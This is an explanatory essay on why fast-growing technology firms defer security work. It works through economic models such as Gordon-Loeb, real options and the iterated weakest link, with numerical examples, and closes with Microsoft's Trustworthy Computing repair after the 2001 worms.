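# The Economics of Deferring Security Investment in Fast-Growing Technology Firms

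## Why growing firms take on security debt

A startup with six engineers must decide how to use a month of their time. They can build access controls, the rules for which employees and programs can read which customer records, or a feature that the company's next large customer has asked for. Every engineer can currently read everything. Nothing has gone wrong so far, and the customer wants an answer by the end of the quarter.

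Fast-growing technology firms often have to choose between building a feature and improving security, and many build the feature. The economics of information security examines why they do so, whether it is a mistake for the firm, and who bears the losses if it goes badly. The field took shape around 2000, and its first cases were operating systems and cash machines. The same questions now arise for companies that train the most capable AI models, where the theft of a model could harm people who never dealt with the company.

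A firm defers security work when it could do the work now but decides to do it later. Security debt is the work a firm has put off, together with the added risk and repair cost that build up until the work is done. The phrase extends "technical debt", which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for code that a team ships quickly and must later rewrite. Bloggers were writing about security debt by 2008 (Jarrett House North, *Technical Debt part II*). Geer and Wysopal (2013) explained in *Security Debt* that it deserves separate treatment because an enemy looks for vulnerabilities and chooses when to use them, whereas an ordinary bug does its damage by accident.

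*Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025), a study of the software company Red Hat, calls security debt "not a well-defined concept" and points out that a firm can inherit flaws from open-source code that others wrote. An inherited flaw becomes the firm's own debt when the firm could fix it but puts it off.

The comparison with a loan is also loose. A lender provides money on agreed terms and usually wants the borrower to survive, but security debt has no lender. Geer and Wysopal compare the attacker to a hostile creditor who has bought the firm's debt and can demand payment at the worst possible moment. However, the attacker never lent the firm money or agreed to a repayment schedule.

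The interest rate on security debt is also unknown. Veracode's *A Financial Model for Application Security Debt* (2011) treated as "interest" the outside factors that turn a hidden flaw into a real cost, such as the price of a breach and the motivation of attackers. Chris Wysopal, who devised that model, conceded in *Application Security Debt and Application Interest Rates* (2011) that the precision "isn't there yet". Two years later, he and Geer still found it unclear which model of interest a firm should use. Security debt also differs from a loan in that a startup that shuts down never does the work it put off, whereas a bankrupt borrower leaves its lender with a loss. Much of the case for sensible deferral rests on this difference.

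### Growth pressure

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that shipping insecure software can be the right decision for the company. He began by noting that the first copy of a program may cost millions to produce, while each extra copy costs almost nothing. If several firms sell similar programs and compete only on price, the price falls toward the cost of an extra copy, and no firm recovers the millions it spent. A software firm therefore has to give customers a reason to pay more.

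Network effects can give growing firms a reason to take on security debt. A product has a network effect when its value to each user depends on how many others have adopted it. Once software developers came to believe that the PC would outsell the Macintosh, they wrote for the PC first. The larger choice of programs drew more buyers to the PC, and those buyers drew more developers. Customers then become locked in because they have bought add-ons and built their work around the product, which makes leaving expensive. Anderson cites a result from network economics that the present value of a firm's customer base should equal what all those customers would spend to switch to a competitor. If 100,000 customers would each have to spend $500 to switch, the base is worth about $50 million.

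Markets with network effects tend toward one dominant firm, and an early lead tends to widen. A company that spends six extra months securing its product may lose the market to a less careful rival. If it ships now, it runs some risk of a breach, but if it wins the market, it can pay for repairs out of its profits. Anderson sums up this attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it perfectly rational in many of these markets.

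He added that security can slow growth even when it costs little to build, because strict controls make work harder for the outside developers whose programs attract customers. A platform company competing for customers therefore has reason to leave such controls out or make them easy to bypass. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, observed that platform vendors commonly ignore security while they build their market position, then add too much once they dominate, to lock customers in.

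How well this argument applies depends on the market. Scheduling software for dentists gains little value as more people use it, so a company that launches six months late may lose six months of sales rather than the whole market. The argument also shows only that a firm weighing costs and benefits could choose to defer security investment, not that firms actually weigh them.

Interviews suggest that many young startups neglect security. For *We are a startup to the core*, Keküllüoğlu and Acar (2022) interviewed 16 developers at young Turkish software startups. Thirteen described testing whether their software worked, and six mentioned testing its security. All the companies used third-party code libraries, but only two participants mentioned considering security when choosing one. One developer said that security does not exist when a startup is new, and that companies add it later, when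 customers or regulators ask for it. Anderson's argument about network effects predicts that sequence. But the researchers attributed the neglect to a lack of awareness, skills and resources, and several of the products, such as call-center infrastructure and wind-turbine optimization, have no obvious network effects. Shortage of time matters outside startups as well. The 26 industry experts interviewed for *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) described teams putting working features ahead of security to meet deadlines, and developers underestimating how much effort security would take.

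### Payoffs nobody can see

A salesperson can demonstrate a new feature, but a month of successful work on access controls produces very little to show. When no breach occurs, the firm often cannot tell whether its controls stopped an attacker or nobody tried. Managers have trouble giving credit for such work, and customers have even less information for judging it.

The economist George Akerlof showed what happens in a market where buyers cannot judge quality, and Anderson applied his example to security. Suppose a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who assumes even odds will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain for sale. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Good cars go unsold even though some buyers would have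 paid $3,000 for one they could recognize.

Suppose two firms sell payroll software to small businesses. One has careful access controls, which add $20 a year to the cost of serving each customer, and the other has none. Both promise strong security on their websites. A buyer who cannot test either promise has no reason to pay the extra $20, so the careful firm must absorb the cost or drop the controls. Anderson and Moore point out that, unlike used-car sellers, software vendors often do not know how secure their own product is, so even an honest vendor may have nothing reliable to disclose.

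A reliable label would help, but labels can attract untrustworthy firms. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recounts Ben Edelman's finding that websites with privacy certificates were more likely than other sites to invade their visitors' privacy.

The lemons problem should be weaker where the buyer is a large company that can hire testers, inspect the supplier's practices and refuse to sign. For the startup with six engineers, access controls might then be the feature the next customer wants. But selling to businesses does not guarantee this. Most companies in the Turkish study sold to businesses, and a developer at one of them thought security was partly the customer's job because the product ran behind the customer's firewall.

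### Breach costs that fall on others

When thieves copy a payroll provider's records, the provider pays for investigators and lawyers and may lose business. This part of the damage, the part that falls on the breached firm, is the private loss. The part that falls on others is the external loss: here it lands on the employees whose bank details the thieves now hold and on the employers who have to help them, and in other cases it may land on other firms or on a whole country. Adding the two gives the social loss:

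*social loss = private loss + external loss*

A firm that looks only to its own accounts ignores the losses a breach imposes on others. Suppose that protection costs $150,000 a year and would remove a 5 percent yearly chance of a breach that would cost the firm $1 million and everyone else $4 million. The expected loss, or the probability of the breach multiplied by the damage, is $50,000 a year for the firm and $250,000 for society as a whole, including the firm. Buying the protection would make society $100,000 a year better off but leave the firm $100,000 a year worse off, so even a careful, well-informed firm could decline it.

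Cash machines were an early example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, whereas customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Moving the loss onto customers therefore seems to have affected how well banks spent their security money as well as how careful they were. The countries also differ in other ways, and the comparison supports the mechanism without measuring its size.

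The economist Hal Varian reasoned that a computer user who would happily pay $100 to protect their own machine would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft.

Software vendors can also shift losses to their customers by contract. Geer and Wysopal note that license agreements routinely disclaim responsibility for flaws and that courts have tended to uphold these disclaimers. A supplier with this protection can treat the interest on its security debt as close to zero, however much its customers lose.

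### Repair costs that rise with delay

Suppose the startup builds the feature, wins the customer and keeps growing. Two years later it has sixty internal programs, nearly all written on the assumption that they can read the whole customer database. To add access controls, the startup now has to change and test each one, and work on new products stops in the meantime. Including the halted product work, adding the controls now takes far more than the original month of work.

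*Strategic Technical Debt* (Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, 2026) calls a shortcut of this kind "contagious" because every component built on top of it adds to the eventual cost of fixing it, so the cost rises with the firm's own success. Even a firm confident of its future, which has good reason to do the work early, can keep deferring it because the next feature is usually as urgent as the last. Deferring again remains the better choice for the firm as long as another quarter of growth is worth more than the rise in the remediation cost.

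Once software reaches a certain size, a full repair may no longer be possible. Geer and Wysopal borrow the phrase "too big to fail" for software so widely installed that nobody can replace it. Engineers can then only add protective software on top, which gives attackers more code to attack. Geer and Wysopal compare the drastic alternative, Microsoft's decision to rebuild its IIS web server from scratch, to declaring bankruptcy.

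The risk from security debt can rise even if the firm's code never changes. Geer and Wysopal warned in 2013 of a "rate shock", a sudden jump in the cost of carrying the debt, and Securosis (2026), a security research firm, describes how AI could cause one. If an attacker's AI can find a flaw, write code to exploit it and start moving through a company's systems before the company can test a patch, old unrepaired flaws become much more dangerous. A company that does not know what its software depends on, or who has access to what, will also struggle to use AI in its own defense. This is an analyst's argument without measurements to support it, but it is a reason a backlog that was tolerable a few years ago might not be now.

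Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari argue that AI also gives firms less reason to take on debt, because when code takes less effort to write, a shortcut saves less and later rework is easier. But they cite early studies in which AI-written code accumulates flaws faster, often without anyone checking which ones are dangerous.

### When deferral is sensible

Aiming for no security debt would be a poor policy for most startups. *Scaling ML Products At Startups* (2023), a guide for practitioners, states that "startups are financed by technical debt". The main reason to accept some debt is that so many startups fail, and protection for a failed product is mostly wasted. About 55 percent of venture-backed startups between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, according to Thought Economics' *entrepreneurship as experimentation*, which summarizes a paper by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014). The often-repeated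 figure of nine failures in ten is wrong, at least for firms with venture capital; Fortune (2017) checked it against an investment firm's records of 27,259 startups.

In a simple example loosely based on Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari's model, suppose a robust product takes ten weeks to build. A quick version takes four weeks, plus eight more weeks of repair if the product succeeds, which has a 30 percent chance. The expected time for the quick version is 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.4 weeks, so it is the better choice even though it takes twelve weeks in total if the product succeeds.

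The robust version can become the better choice when a firm whose product fails changes direction instead of closing, because well-built parts carry over into the next product. If those parts would save seven weeks on the next product, choosing the quick version loses that saving in the 70 percent of cases where the first product fails. The quick version's expected time then rises to 6.4 + 0.7 × 7 = 11.3 weeks, which is longer than the robust version's.

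This reasoning assumes that a shortcut costs the firm something only if the firm succeeds. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari propose asking whether each shortcut could cost the firm anything even if it closed tomorrow. A design that can serve only one customer would not, because a closed firm never has to rebuild it. A password written into the program's code could, because a thief can use it this week whatever the firm's prospects. They call shortcuts of the second kind "toxic" and prove that taking the same shortcut without the security hole is never worse for the firm. By that test, the six engineers could put off detailed permission levels until the company has enough staff to need them, but should close any route through which an outsider could copy the customer database today.

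The proof assumes that the firm can remove the security hole at no extra cost, which is often untrue. When a robust build cost more than a quick build with a hole, the quick build still came out ahead in 7 to 18 percent of simulated situations under one set of assumptions. The paper is theoretical and has no data on actual firms, but its results suggest that a startup short of time and money may sometimes do best for itself by leaving a known hole open. The model counts only the startup's own losses, but customers whose records leak remain exposed after the company has closed.

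## Models of how much to spend on security, and when

A startup that accepts some security debt still has to decide how much security to buy and how much of it can wait. Economists have mostly modeled these decisions separately. The standard model of how much to spend covers a single period, so a firm in it can't defer spending, and timing needs separate models.

### The last dollar of security

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, imagine a firm that holds a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan, and can pay for extra protection. Four quantities describe its position:

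- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more.
- *L*, the potential loss, is the damage a breach would do to the firm, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks.
- *z* is the amount the firm spends on extra security.
- *S(z, v)* is the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent *z*.

The firm's expected loss is *vL* before it spends anything and *S(z, v)L* afterwards. Its net benefit is the reduction in expected loss minus the spending:

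*net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm can push that chance as close to zero as it likes without ever reaching zero. It should therefore keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

*−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1*

A firm does best to increase its security spending until an extra dollar would save less than a dollar. If even the first dollar would save less than that, the firm does best to spend nothing.

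A numerical answer requires a formula for *S*. Gordon and Loeb worked with two, here called the power form and the exponential form:

*power form: S = v / (az + 1)^b*

*exponential form: S = v^(az + 1)*

In both, a larger *a* means that money buys more protection. In the power form, a larger *b* makes the risk fall faster.

In the power form with *b* = 1, *v* = 0.4 and *a* = 1 per $1 million, *S* = 0.4/(*z* + 1), with *z* in millions. If an attack is certain and a breach would cost the firm $10 million, the expected loss before any spending is $4 million. The firm should spend until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which happens when 4/(*z* + 1)² = 1, or at $1 million. Spending that much halves the chance of a breach to 20 percent and the expected loss to $2 million. A second million would reduce the expected loss by only another $0.67 million.

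Now suppose the firm bears only $2.5 million of the $10 million and its customers bear the rest. The condition becomes 1/(*z* + 1)² = 1, so *z* = 0. The first dollar only breaks even, and every later dollar loses money. The technology, the attackers and the total damage are the same, but the firm's best spending has dropped from $1 million to nothing. This follows from the definition of *L*, which *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) describes as a loss to the firm or, in the terms used here, only the private loss.

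The same formula gives the results for shares in between:

| Share of the $10m loss the firm bears | Firm's best spending | Chance of a breach | Expected social loss | Social loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0 | 40% | $4.00m | $4.00m |
| 50% | $0.41m | 28% | $2.83m | $3.24m |
| 75% | $0.73m | 23% | $2.31m | $3.04m |
| 100% | $1.00m | 20% | $2.00m | $3.00m |

Raising the firm's share of the loss from 25 to 50 percent achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement, while raising it from 75 to 100 percent adds very little. A different breach function would change these proportions, but in this example a firm that bears only part of the loss can behave almost as if it bore all of it.

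Gordon and colleagues extended the model to external losses in 2015. They found that counting those losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37 percent of the expected external loss, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues, 2024). In the example, the expected external loss is $3 million and the best level of spending rises by $1 million, or 33 percent of that loss.

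*L* is hard to estimate in practice. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later explanation of the model, uses the value of the information as the potential loss, but the two can differ greatly. A payroll firm whose records are stolen still has its own copy, so it may lose much less than the records are worth to it, or much more if its customers leave.

Gordon and Loeb also restrict the model to losses of limited size. They assume a risk-neutral firm, which would be as happy with a gamble worth $50,000 on average as with $50,000 for certain. They concede that this assumption becomes unrealistic when a loss would be catastrophic, and they exclude national and public assets. This restriction matters for a startup that one bad breach could close and for AI companies whose models a foreign state might steal.

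### The 37 percent bound

The model is best known for its result that, with either formula, the firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss (exactly 1/*e*, where *e* is the constant 2.718...).

The exponential form shows where the number comes from. Each extra dollar there removes the same share of whatever risk remains. If *k* stands for that share (*k* = −*a* ln *v*), the condition for the last dollar gives a best spending of ln(*kvL*)/*k*. Dividing by the expected loss *vL* and writing *x* for *kvL* leaves

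*best spending ÷ expected loss = ln(x) / x*

This ratio reaches its maximum of 1/*e* when *x* = *e*. In the power form, the maximum is (*b*/(*b* + 1))^(*b* + 1), which is 25 percent for *b* = 1 and 30 percent for *b* = 2. It rises toward 1/*e* as *b* grows. The firm that spent $1 million against an expected loss of $4 million was at the 25 percent maximum.

Gordon and Loeb's bound is a maximum, and they say the best level of spending is usually far below it. Some later accounts treat it as a target. Maréchal and colleagues, for example, summarize the result as an optimal investment level of 37 percent. If the model's assumptions held, a firm that followed that rule would usually overspend.

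Gordon and Loeb introduced their model with a survey in which 91 percent of respondents had detected a breach within the past year, at an average cost of over $2 million for those that gave a figure. They took this as a sign that many firms were spending too little. Their own model weakens that inference, because the firm in the example spends the optimal amount for itself and still has a 20 percent chance of a breach.

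Under the exponential form, it can be best to spend nothing on protecting a very weak system. With *a* = 1 per $1 million and *L* = $10 million, the best spending is about $1.4 million when *v* is 0.4, peaks at about $2.7 million when *v* is around 0.75, and falls to zero once *v* passes roughly 0.89. When nearly every attack succeeds, a dollar of protection hardly changes the odds. A startup where every engineer can read every record might be in that position. Under the power form, however, the best spending only rises with vulnerability, so a startup would need to know which form describes its own systems before relying on either.

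Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 percent limit holds for every breach function that meets their conditions, and it does not. According to *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006), Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples. He dropped the assumption that each dollar achieves less than the one before. One of his functions is an S-shaped logistic curve, on which early spending achieves little and later spending achieves much more. This is plausible for some security work. For example, if a startup restricts what fifty-nine of its sixty internal programs can read, a thief can still use the sixtieth.

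Hausken's functions break Gordon and Loeb's conditions, so they left the original question unanswered. Willemson answered it with a function that has a price *B* for complete protection:

*S = v × (1 − z/B)^k for spending below B, and zero from there on*

If the expected loss is $4 million, complete protection also costs $4 million, and *k* is barely above 2, the optimal spending is just under $2 million, or just under half of the expected loss. The original conditions rule out complete protection, but Willemson showed that the function can be changed beyond the optimal spending level to meet every condition without changing the answer. He then dropped the technical requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, which allows *k* to approach 1. As it does, each dollar buys almost as much protection as the last, and the optimal spending approaches 100 percent of the expected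 loss.

According to Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Baryshnikov and Lelarge later proved separately that the limit holds for every "log-convex" breach function. In such a function, no dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Willemson's function is not log-convex because the last few dollars before complete protection remove nearly all the remaining risk.

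The bound is therefore a reasonable guide for work whose returns diminish steadily, such as buying more monitoring, but a poor one for work that brings benefits only when it is nearly finished. More broadly, Willemson argues that there is no reason to think any of the standard functions describes a real system. He wanted researchers to look for functions that fit actual cases, and expected these to differ between applications.

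### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb also assume that nothing the firm does changes the probability of an attack. A thief who attacks for money would presumably look at the defenses first. Ebel and Mitra adapted a Cold War model of weapons deployment to include such a thief. The firm first chooses its spending, and the attacker then chooses how many attempts to make, paying a fixed cost for each. If one attempt succeeds with probability *s*, then *y* attempts give at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*. The attacker adds attempts as long as the next one is worth more than it costs.

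In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a breach costs the firm $100,000 and earns the attacker the same amount, while each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. Once the chance of success per attempt falls below about 9.5 percent, attacking is unprofitable and the attacker stays away. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that point the "price of deterrence".

Partial protection can be poor value against such an attacker. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, the attacker makes about 1.4 attempts (the model allows fractions) and breaks in 96 percent of the time. If the firm cuts each attempt's chance of success to 24 percent, the attacker makes about 3.7 attempts and still breaks in 63 percent of the time. The chance that an attempt succeeds falls by almost three quarters, but the risk of a breach falls by only a third. In this example, the firm does best either to pay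 for full deterrence or to spend nothing. With other breach functions, an amount in between can be best.

Ebel and Mitra found that the best amount to spend generally exceeds Gordon and Loeb's figure. In the $100,000 example, with the exponential form and *a* = 1 per $10,000, their formulas give about $23,900 at a starting vulnerability of 50 percent, compared with $17,900 in the model without a responsive attacker. At 79 percent, the firm should spend about $89,800, compared with $26,400. At about 80 percent, deterrence costs more than the firm expects to lose without it, and the best amount drops to zero.

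A firm has to spend more to deter attackers when attacks become cheaper. If each attempt cost the attacker $1,000 instead of $10,000, the firm that starts at 50 percent would have to spend about $56,500 to keep the attacker away. If Securosis's warning about AI-assisted attacks proved right, those attacks would have this effect even for a firm whose own systems had not changed.

To use the model, a firm must know the attacker's costs and rewards, which few startups could estimate, and the model covers only attackers who want money and calculate well. Even so, it shows a weakness in the common practice of doing a little security work each quarter. If the work done so far leaves an attack profitable, the startup may have paid for most of the protection but received little of it.

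### The price of a year's delay

None of these models accounts for timing. Gordon and Loeb state that their single-period model omits the time value of money and the advantage of moving first. A short calculation can add timing, using figures invented for illustration.

The startup can build its access controls now for $1 million. If it waits a year:

- the repair will cost 50 percent more, or $1.5 million;
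- there is a 20 percent chance that the firm fails first and never pays for the repair;
- a discount rate of 10 percent applies, so a dollar due in a year counts as about 91 cents today;
- there is a 5 percent chance of a breach during the year that costs the firm $2 million.

The expected repair bill is 0.8 × $1.5 million ÷ 1.1, or about $1.09 million. The expected breach loss is 0.05 × $2 million, or $0.10 million, which is not discounted because a breach could happen at any time in the year. Waiting costs about $1.19 million in total, $0.19 million more than doing the work now. The firm should wait only if a year of faster product work is worth more than this difference.

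The answer depends far more on some inputs than on others. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the rest held constant, before waiting became cheaper even for a firm that gained nothing from speed.

| Input | Starting value | Waiting is cheaper if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the firm fails first | 20% | above 34% |
| Rise in the repair cost | 50% | below about 24% |
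| Discount rate | 10% | above about 33% |
| Chance of a breach during the year | 5% | (no value is low enough) |

Even with no risk of a breach, waiting would cost $1.09 million. For this firm, the decision depends mainly on how fast the repair cost grows and how likely the firm is to survive, so a founder who argues that a breach is unlikely has not shown that waiting is cheap. Investors who demand a return of 30 percent or more from a startup do so partly because it may fail. A firm that uses their rate as its discount rate and also applies a separate probability of failure therefore counts the same risk twice.

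Breach risk matters much more when losses outside the firm are counted. Suppose the same breach would also cost customers $8 million, and a year of faster growth is worth $0.3 million to the firm. The firm gains $0.11 million by waiting, but its customers bear an expected loss of $0.4 million.

The calculation also shows how a firm can put off the same work year after year. If the repair cost keeps rising by half each year and nothing else changes, another year's wait must be worth $0.19 million in the first year, $0.24 million in the second and $0.30 million in the third to be justified. By the end of the third year the $1 million job costs almost $3.4 million, although the amount needed to justify one more delay never rose sharply. The firm should reconsider waiting if its chance of surviving improves. If its chance of failing drops from 20 to 5 percent after the first year, the second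 year's wait must be worth $0.54 million instead of $0.24 million.

Software engineers often assume a far steeper rise than 50 percent. Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, reproduce a set of estimates of what it costs to correct software at each stage, relative to correcting it while the team is still writing the requirements:

| Stage at which the team makes the correction | Relative cost |
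|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 5 to 7 |
| Building | 10 to 26 |
| Testing | 50 to 177 |
| Operation | 100 to 1,000 |

If a year's delay raised the repair cost tenfold, waiting would be cheaper only for a firm with a more than 90 percent chance of failing. But the estimates concern software in general, and Heitzenrater and colleagues acknowledge that good measurements for security are scarce. The figures also seem rough, since the last row spans a tenfold range. They compare stages of a project rather than years, so they apply most directly to a startup that has not yet designed its product. For a startup with a live product, most of the increase has already happened, and later repair costs depend on how much it builds on top of the flaw.

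### Waiting to learn

The firm in that calculation knew all its probabilities and learned nothing by waiting. Real firms are often unsure whether a threat matters to them, and waiting a year may settle the question. In *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) used this to explain why firms so often spend on security only after a breach. They treated a security project as a real option, a right to invest that the firm can use now or keep for later. A firm that invests now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and the value of that chance is the option value of waiting.

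Suppose a security control costs $1 million, and there is a 40 percent chance that criminals will target the startup's kind of product. If they do, the unprotected firm will lose $0.5 million in the first year and another $3 million in total after that. If they do not, it will lose nothing. Buying the control today saves an average of $1.4 million (0.4 × $3.5 million), for a net gain of $0.4 million. By the usual cost-benefit test, the firm should buy it.

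The firm can do better by waiting a year to see whether criminals attack. In the 60 percent of cases where they do not, it saves the $1 million it would have spent on the control. In the other 40 percent, it loses $0.5 million before it buys the control. Ignoring discounting, waiting therefore saves $0.6 million and costs $0.2 million on average, so the option value is $0.4 million, which doubles the net gain to $0.8 million. If the first year of attacks would cost more than $1.5 million, the firm should buy the control immediately.

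Greater uncertainty makes it more attractive to delay security investment, so getting information early reduces the benefit of waiting. According to Maréchal and colleagues, a 2015 paper by Gordon and colleagues applied this idea to firms that share information about attacks. If a startup can learn from a competitor's breach that criminals are interested in firms like it, it has less to gain from waiting for a breach of its own, so it invests sooner.

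The reasoning works only if the firm learns something during the year. A startup that keeps no record of who reads its customer database could suffer a theft and finish the year believing nobody was interested. Basic monitoring is a poor candidate for deferral because a firm without it cannot learn from waiting.

### Fixing the weakest link

Attackers can also show a firm where to spend. Böhme and Moore (2010) modeled this process as the "iterated weakest link", in which a firm and an attacker meet repeatedly. The firm owns something valuable that the attacker could reach by many routes, each of which the firm can block by buying a particular defense. The firm knows what every defense costs but has only a rough idea of how expensive each route is for the attacker, who knows exactly.

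Before the first round, the firm blocks the routes it believes are cheapest to attack. The attacker then picks the cheapest route still open and uses it if the theft would be profitable. The firm takes a loss but learns which route was weakest, and can block it before the next round. The attacker then moves on to the cheapest remaining route. The attacks stop when every open route costs more than the theft would bring in.

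In Böhme and Moore's illustration, a firm blocks routes 1 and 2 and expects route 3 to be the next weakest, but the attacker uses route 4. If the firm had also blocked route 3 in advance, it would have paid for that defense and suffered the attack anyway. If it waits until after the attack, it pays to block route 4 instead.

When British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, they correctly predicted that domestic fraud in shops and with lost or stolen cards would fall. They did not foresee how quickly criminals would change methods. Thieves used cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks, and fraud in purchases made without the physical card rose far above the forecasts. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments.

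To compare preparing with reacting, Böhme and Moore gave the firm an asset worth $1 million that earns 5 percent each round. A successful attack costs the firm $25,000. The attacker has 25 possible routes. The cheapest should cost the attacker about $15,000, and each further route $1,000 more. Böhme and Moore varied how badly the firm misjudges those costs, from zero (it knows them exactly) to eight (its ranking is mostly guesswork). One version of the firm must buy all its defenses at the start, and the other can add more after each attack.

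| | Error 0 | Error 1 | Error 4 | Error 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All defenses bought at the start** | | | | |
| Defenses bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| **Defenses can be added later** | | | | |
| Defenses bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
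| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

A firm that knows the attacker's costs gains nothing by waiting. It blocks eleven routes and leaves the twelfth open, because using that route would cost the attacker $26,000, more than the $25,000 the attack would yield if the attacker gains what the firm loses. When the firm's estimate of those costs has a small error, a firm that can react to attacks starts with nine defenses, while one that cannot starts with twelve. The firm that can react suffers attacks in 6.1 percent of rounds rather than 2.4 percent, but it wastes less on unnecessary defenses, and its return on security spending is 52.8 percent rather than 31.2 percent.

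When the error is large, a firm that must buy all its defenses at the start cannot tell which are worth having, so it buys none and suffers an attack in every round. A firm that can react buys seven and suffers attacks in about one round in six. The option to add defenses later leads the firm to buy more protection at the start and leaves it richer and much safer. This is a stronger argument for staged spending than the claim that breaches are rare.

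Böhme and Moore concluded that some breaches in the news may be side effects of a sensible strategy rather than engineering failures. The firm in their model holds back on security even though it bears every loss itself, so losses that fall on others are not the only possible reason for low spending. But a breach alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A firm following their strategy watches for attacks and closes each route that proves worth closing, which the Turkish startups that never considered security when choosing code libraries were not doing.

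### When reacting is too late

Up-front costs weaken the case for waiting to upgrade security until after an attack. Some defenses require a large investment before they provide any protection, and a firm that upgrades after each attack may pay that cost repeatedly. When Böhme and Moore added these sunk costs to the model, a firm with moderate uncertainty bought more protection at the start.

The model supports waiting on defenses such as a firewall rule or a second login step, which a startup can usually add within days of an attack at about the price it would have paid beforehand. It gives much less support for putting off access controls that require changes to sixty programs, because the startup would have to rebuild much of its product while the attacker still had a way in.

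Firms can also pay to find their weak points before an attacker does. Heitzenrater and colleagues extended the weakest-link model to include design review, code review, and security testing before release. In their model, this work reduces the firm's uncertainty about its weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. It also raises the overall return on security spending and lowers costs after release. They assumed that the product is new and self-contained, that it moves through its stages in order, and that the team correctly repairs every flaw it finds. A startup that rewrites its product every few weeks is far from meeting those conditions, though it could still hire someone to attack its systems and report what worked.

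Both the real-options argument and the weakest-link model hold only if the firm can survive its losses. In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack costs 2.5 percent of the asset's value, so the firm can absorb several and still profit from what it learns. Heitzenrater and colleagues list the absence of catastrophic attacks among the model's conditions, along with small sunk costs, real uncertainty about the attacker and the ability to respond. If the first successful attack takes the entire customer database and drives away most customers, the firm may not survive to use what it learned.

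The firm must also notice the loss and bear it itself. Böhme and Moore warn that they count only the defender's own costs, and that governments may need to act where low spending harms others. A firm may also miss a theft, since a thief can copy its database while leaving the original in place and every program running. The startup would then enter the next round with the same vulnerability, and its accounts would show no loss from waiting.

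## How Microsoft shipped first and repaired later

Microsoft has twice put off security work while competing for a market, first with Windows in the 1990s and again with its cloud business after 2014, and both times it later had to make a large repair. The company, journalists and a government review board have all described what happened, so these cases are far better documented than those of most startups. But unlike the startup with six engineers, Microsoft could spend $100 million on a repair.

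### Windows and the worms

Microsoft spent the early 1990s making Windows the standard for desktop computers and the later 1990s catching up on the web. CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* (2002) recounts that its co-founder, Bill Gates, started the web push with a memo about an internet "tidal wave". Anderson thought it rational to ship early and fix later in markets like these. One result of this approach was that Outlook, Microsoft's email program, let malicious attachments launch automatically for years. The Register complained that Microsoft made the simple change that stopped this only after years of public humiliation.

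The consequences became hard to ignore in 2001, when several worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, spread through Windows machines. Code Red infected more than 300,000 computers in two weeks, according to an ABC News figure that Microsoft repeats. It attacked IIS, the web server that Microsoft later rebuilt from scratch. Microsoft bused engineers to its support center to help answer the phones (Infosecurity Magazine, 2014). In December, less than two months after Windows XP went on sale, outside researchers announced a flaw in it (Thurrott, *Programming Windows*).

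In a memo to all employees on January 15, 2002, Gates introduced Trustworthy Computing and told them to choose security whenever it competed with a new feature. A spokesman denied that any particular attack had prompted the memo. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), security engineer Michael Howard recalls spending two hours the previous December explaining software vulnerabilities to Gates and leaving him a copy of a book on writing secure code.

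Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows. It took more than 8,500 engineers off their projects, trained many of them in security and had them review the existing code. *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002) reported that the halt lasted nearly two months and cost at least $100 million. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) attributed most of that cost to the pause in writing code.

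That works out at about $11,800 per engineer, or roughly $70,000 a year, which suggests that the figure covers wages. It probably leaves out whatever Microsoft lost by selling its next products later. In March, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2002) noted that the next Windows server release had slipped, and that Microsoft and its partners were counting on it to drive upgrades. Microsoft mainly blamed the security push, though the firm suspected that other development problems might have contributed. The full remediation cost was therefore probably higher than $100 million, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

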